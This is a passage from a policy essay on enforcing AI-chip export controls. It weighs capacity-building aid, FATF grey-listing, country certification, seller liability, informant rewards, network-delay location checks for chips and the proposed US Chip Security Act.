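The United States helps other governments through the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme. Its advisers help draft control lists and licensing laws, teach customs officers to recognise listed goods, and supply inspection equipment. The European Union's Partner-to-Partner programme sends export-control specialists from member states to do similar work. The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee passes requests for help to states and organisations that have offered it, but runs no projects itself.

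This help is for countries that lack the means to enforce controls. It would have suited Malaysia in 2003, where centrifuge parts were not on any control list and nuclear specialists could not identify them from photographs. It is also fairly cheap, since the American programme has cost tens of millions of dollars a year for dozens of countries.

There is little evidence on whether foreign training programmes reduce illicit shipments. They usually report only how many people they trained and how many laws they helped to pass. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors examined a related EU initiative on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and found that it had a general aim but no objectives specific enough to measure results against. Stinnett and colleagues found a link between state capacity and export controls by comparing states, not by testing foreign training.

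Equipment can also sit unused. In 2002 GAO described a radiation monitor that spent about two years in the basement of an American embassy because officials could not agree about its power supply. Corruption is a harder problem. GAO reported in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) that the United States had spent about $178 million on radiation detectors for 36 countries, and that American officials worried corrupt border guards would switch them off or ignore the alarms. The American officials planned to send the alarm data to a national command centre as well, so that several officials would see each alarm.

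The deterrence calculation shows why this could help. In the invented example, officials detect 30 percent of shipments and 60 percent of them take bribes, so the smuggler expects to lose $2.49 million and goes ahead. If a second official sees the same alarm and is just as likely to take a bribe, the chance that both accept is only 36 percent. With $0.5 million for each of them, the smuggler's expected cost is

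0.3 × (0.36 × $1m + 0.64 × $20m) = $3.95 million

which is more than the $3 million he would gain. But this works only if the two officials decide independently. If they answer to the same corrupt superior, the smuggler can buy both with one payment.

The main objection to capacity building is that a better-trained officer also has a better idea of how much he could charge for staying silent. That is a good reason to combine training with checks by a second person, but not to leave honest officers untrained. Aid also gives local officials contracts and equipment to allocate, which they can exploit. Bunn gives the example of a Russian who wanted a few percent of each security contract. Training does not help when officials are unwilling to enforce the controls, as with the Kazakh officials who let European electronics through to Russia even though they could already recognise a computer.

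### Pressure on governments

The best-studied source of outside pressure is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It sets standards for laws, banks and police, and assessors from other countries judge how well each country meets them. Countries that fail to fix serious weaknesses during an observation period go on a public "grey list". The FATF can't fine anyone, so the pressure comes mostly from banks and investors, which treat business with listed countries as riskier.

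In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country went on the gray list.

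The estimate may be too high. Countries go on the list when their institutions are doing badly, and investors may have been leaving for that reason. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to adjust for, but this can't account for influences that nobody measured. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a more modest effect in records of payments between banks. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right, but together they suggest the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

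This pressure improves laws more readily than it improves enforcement. In a 2022 review of its own standards, the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent ten years earlier. About half of the countries it had assessed had the laws needed to find out who really owned a company, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively. Compute providers need ownership information to check their customers, so a country can satisfy much of the FATF's legal checklist and still be of little help to them.

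The grey list therefore helps where a government is unwilling to legislate, and sometimes where it is unwilling to enforce its laws. It does little where a government lacks the means, and may make matters worse by reducing its revenue. Banks often respond to a listing by dropping small customers such as charities and money-transfer firms, because checking them costs more than they bring in. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. The FATF now gives the poorest countries more time, and normally reviews them for the list only if they pose a significant risk.

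The FATF has listed some rich countries, including the United Arab Emirates from 2022 to 2024, but never the United States. FATF assessors found in 2016 that American rules on company ownership did not meet the standard. Congress later required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. A listed country could fairly complain that it faces penalties for a weakness that a more powerful country can keep.

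Governments also have a reason to try to influence a rating that moves billions of dollars. In 2021 the World Bank ended its *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm, after investigators found that staff had altered data in ways that favoured China and Saudi Arabia. FATF members decide listings collectively, which makes it difficult to sway a listing by bribing one assessor but leaves many opportunities for diplomatic favours.

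#### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for how states oversee AI and certify countries whose regulation meets them. Each country would still supervise its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones or to import goods from them that were made with AI. Belfield's plan would similarly make chip imports depend on certified oversight.

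An organisation with a few hundred inspectors could plausibly assess national regulators, whereas assessing every developer and data centre would take far more people. Assessing only regulators would also give it access to fewer company secrets. The US Federal Aviation Administration already rates other countries' aviation regulators. When it downgraded Malaysia's in November 2019, Malaysian airlines could no longer add flights to the United States. Malaysia regained the higher rating in October 2022. A fairly capable government fixed its regulator when it had a clear reason to, though one case can't show how often this happens.

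Certification would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. Aviation inspectors can check whether a regulator keeps maintenance records and employs qualified staff, while experts still disagree about what a competent AI regulator should test. The import ban may be the weakest part, because customs officers cannot tell whether a company designed a shoe with a forbidden model. The chip ban is more practical as long as a few countries make all the best chips, and it would give a reluctant government a strong reason to act.

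The most serious objection is that a certificate might reward good paperwork, as the grey list often has. Certifiers could reduce this risk by testing results directly, for example by posing as customers of a country's compute providers, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman did with firms that set up companies. They would still face pressure from large countries that expect to pass, and Trager and colleagues' plan depends on those same countries being willing to cut off trade with countries that fail.

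### Making sellers answer for their customers

Exporting governments have more control over companies on their own territory than over those abroad, and their power over a chip weakens each time somebody resells it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips.

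Deliberate ignorance is no defence, and that now matters for Nvidia. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that on 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang accepted, in closed-door questioning by Congress, that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that it had never knowingly sold to a buyer it expected to divert them. Investigators will probably look for the point at which ignorance became deliberate.

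The foreign reseller is liable too, since American law still applies to the goods after they are exported. But Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing chips through foreign companies' records may be impractical unless their governments cooperate. They suggest that exporters or auditors trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, mainly to catch direct sales to banned buyers. They rate this check's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge the papers. They rate customer checks before the sale somewhat higher, particularly when software compares company filings to find hidden owners.

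Seller liability works around all three causes of weak enforcement, because a company in California will do the checking if officials in a transit country can't or won't. But it also gives buyers a reason to bribe the company's sales and compliance staff, as the charges in Taiwan suggest. Avellar and Grunewald would let BIS accredit independent auditors to take over some of the checks. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, that would recreate the problem in Gujarat, where auditors reported honestly only after researchers changed who chose, paid and rechecked them.

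Heavier liability may also lead sellers to stop supplying whole countries, as Nvidia did when it suspended deliveries to Thailand and its neighbours. An honest Thai data centre could respond by offering a way to check where its chips are without relying on Thai officials, which is one of the better arguments for location verification.

### Paying people to inform

Tips exposed both Karni and the Aperia group in Singapore, so governments have good reason to encourage more of them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would give informers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and the informer would get an update every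 30 days. The House still had to vote on the bill, which was not one of the three chip measures that leaders of both chambers cleared for the annual defence bill in December.

Rewards for informants would make each additional partner a greater risk to a smuggler. Suppose nine people know about a scheme and each has an independent 5 percent chance of informing. The chance that at least one informs is 37 percent. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least one informs rises to 61 percent. Rewards work where local officials are bribed or lack the means to enforce controls, because a warehouse clerk can still report the scheme to Washington. They can also work where a foreign government is unwilling to act.

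The best evidence on rewarding informers comes from American corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 large cases and found that employees had exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health-care companies often defraud public insurance programmes, and American law pays informers a share of what the government recovers from such frauds. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Rewards may also work less well where enforcement is weak, because these employees lived in a country whose courts could protect them.

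The Senate bill would forbid employers to dismiss or harass someone for a lawful report, and would provide for confidentiality. These protections would be much weaker for the people who know most about chip smuggling. An American law would do little for a clerk in Bangkok whose employer has friends in the police, and nothing for an engineer in a Shanghai data centre.

The reward favours reports about established companies because it is a share of the fines collected, and judging agents by their fines would have much the same effect. A penalty the size of Cadence's would earn an informant $9.5 million to $28.5 million, while exposing an empty shell company like Hao Global might earn almost nothing. Reports about established companies could still be useful, because the largest known diversions began with orders to well-known server makers.

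Someone who knows about a crime can also blackmail the smuggler by threatening to claim the reward unless he pays more than the government would. Polinsky and Shavell's warning about framing innocent people also applies, though an invented tip earns nothing unless it leads to a fine. The bill excludes federal employees acting in the course of their duties, so an American inspector couldn't claim a reward for doing his job.

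More tips would not necessarily mean more cases, because BIS already has more leads than it can handle, according to Kessler. A 60-day deadline can force BIS to open a file, but agents still have to investigate it. Without more agents, judging tips not credible will become a convenient way for BIS to drop awkward ones.

### Checking where a chip is

A more direct way to avoid relying on local officials is to check a chip's location remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, proposes estimating the location from how quickly the chip answers a message over the network. This is less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS works poorly for this purpose because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's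 walls and are easy to fake.

The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the answer back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that particular chip and that nobody recorded it earlier.
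4. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the highest speed the signal could have reached, the chip is no further away than

d = ½ × t × v

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip in a data centre in southern Malaysia answers a landmark in Singapore with a round trip of 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Malaysia to relay messages to a chip in Shenzhen, but the messages would still have to make the whole journey, so the answer would arrive too late. A replica like the ones in the Supermicro case would also fail, because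 it has no chip to sign the answer.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator with a fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is if the server assumes that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. The server can avoid this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit for the answer from Malaysia then rises from 200 to 300 kilometres, which still rules out China. A bigger risk is that someone takes control of a landmark server and reports false times, or extracts a chip's key and puts it in a computer near the landmark.

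A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026) describes a related technique that identifies rented chips by their physical behaviour instead of a built-in key. It explains that a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is outside a forbidden region, because the operator can always add delay. In the paper's tests, the method placed one chip to within 79 kilometres, but another only to within 298 kilometres because the nearest reliable landmark was further away. The operator can also cut the power or refuse to run the check.

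A regulator would therefore have to require chips to respond regularly and quickly, and investigate any that stop responding. This seems manageable because few chips go out of service for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year. If a tenant flew 800 of them abroad, the change would appear in the landmark server's records within a day or so, but the import declarations that Malaysia plans to collect would stay the same.

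The cost is small for a business of this size. IAPS estimated that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the method would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Nvidia has said it is developing a version of the method, and researchers have demonstrated a simple one on H100s.

#### What a location check misses

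The check works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it. If a smuggler diverts a crate from an airport warehouse, the check won't reveal the diversion until the buyer's chips fail to appear online. By then, the chips may be running in China, disconnected from any landmark. A rule could require the seller to withhold each shipment until the chips in the previous one have checked in, which would limit the loss to one order.

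The check also doesn't show who is using a chip, or for what. The chips that Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba in Malaysia would have passed every time. Customer checks under the BIS rule on remote access have to address that problem. Monitoring what chips are doing would take other technology. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy by analyzing power use, network traffic and processor activity, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to disguise their work. Meters inside the chip that count calculations would be harder to fool, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and then another four years to become widespread.

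Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining several checks. The ratings below are their own judgements, because nobody has measured how often any of these checks catches a smuggler.

| Check | How it works | Rated effectiveness | How an operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | Landmark servers time a chip's signed replies | High | Compromised landmark, stolen key |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers and test the machines | High | Replicas with copied labels |
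| Random return request | Operator sends chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours | High | Chips with swapped serial numbers |
| Live video | Staff or fixed cameras show inspectors the racks | Medium | AI-generated video |

Asking data centres to return chips for inspection deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 200. If BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that the operator still has all ten is only about 11 percent. If the missing chips went from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, the operator could fly one back in about four hours, but would first have to get it out of somebody else's working server. The method requires little travel by BIS staff, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

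Location checks on chips address bribery and a lack of resources in the host country because they don't involve local officials. They help less when the host government is unwilling to enforce the rules. Foreign officials may learn that chips are missing, but they still need someone in the country to search the warehouse and arrest the people responsible.

Much of the opportunity for corruption would move to whoever runs the landmarks and decides which chips to investigate when they don't respond. At Toamasina, IT staff defeated an outside company's software by briefly cutting off the data it received. Nvidia plans to run the servers for its own version, so it would be reporting on customers it profits from. In the Megaspeed inquiry, Nvidia's count of its customer's chips was reportedly short by 50,000, which is a good reason to let BIS or an independent auditor see the raw results.

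### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia has voluntarily begun to require some of these checks. In November 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence, a tracking tool that already covered more than 100,000 chips, compulsory for some overseas cloud providers, and it promised to visit customers after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not said what happens to a provider that refuses.

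The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it that month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Foster concedes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its later announcement makes his account more believable.

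On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the act to the defence bill, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. This was the last approval that congressional leaders needed. The bill was also to include two other measures on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* describes a possible clash with President Trump over the measures, so the act was likely but not certain to become law.

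The act's effect will depend heavily on the Commerce Department. The version that sponsors filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June gives the department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Companies could comply by timing a chip's replies, through periodic inspections or, according to Newsroom America, by providing their own statements. If Commerce accepts such statements, the act will rely on the same kind of evidence that smugglers have already falsified.

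Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found other weaknesses in the committee's text, though she has no legal training. "Periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. The text allows a year for the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. A central record of where each exported chip is would be optional, and without it officials will find it hard to know which chips should be responding.

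The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is little compared with what BIS asked for in 2027 alone, but it also suggests that nobody expects the act to pay for many new investigators. The act would help the government find chips but, as the Argentine news site Infobae notes, would not let anyone switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect.

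#### Sovereignty, privacy and lost sales

A government may not want another country's checks running inside its data centres. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections when the measures moved into the defence bill in July. Chinese authorities had earlier questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure, and Nvidia answered that they contained no hidden access and no "kill switch" for disabling them remotely. Countries friendly to the United States could reasonably worry that a location check will later become a kill switch.

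*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill's text says it can't be read to require kill switches or any mechanism that may hinder how a chip works. This is a fair answer about the present bill, but it doesn't bind a later Congress, and Foster's licensing plan is close to what the critics fear.

Buyers would have more reason to trust the mechanism if they could examine it themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss this for a more ambitious device, a separate processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip. They suggest that rival countries review an open design together, or that each supply a component that would block a hidden weakness in the other's. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they tested one in a thousand at random, they would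 have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one device from a set of 1,000 that had been tampered with. But a jointly designed system would take years, and the act's first deadline is one year away.

A timing check raises a weaker privacy objection than most kinds of monitoring. It reveals which chip answered and roughly how far it is from the landmark, but none of the data the chip is processing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft bill excluded consumer hardware and put off more intrusive monitoring until after a study. The register is the sensitive part, because a list of every customer's chips and their locations would be valuable to competitors and thieves. Whoever keeps it will need to guard against their own staff selling it.

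The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups have warned that tracking AI chips could cost too much and still fail. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, likewise argued that tracking was not yet workable and might do more harm than good. Nvidia's own product has since removed much of the doubt about feasibility. The fear of losing customers to Huawei is harder to dismiss. According to The Business Times, the strongest remaining argument against the new measures is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market to grow in.

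That argument is mainly about banning sales to China, which the United States could do with or without location checks. The checks would reduce sales only if honest buyers in other countries disliked them enough to accept a worse product. In 2025 Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind American suppliers in both quality and scale, so few buyers had a real alternative. If Chinese production catches up, more buyers will have one, and the United States will find it harder to impose any condition on its chips. In the meantime, location checks could win back some sales, because a Thai data centre that can prove where its chips are gives Nvidia a reason to resume deliveries even if Nvidia does not trust Thai customs.
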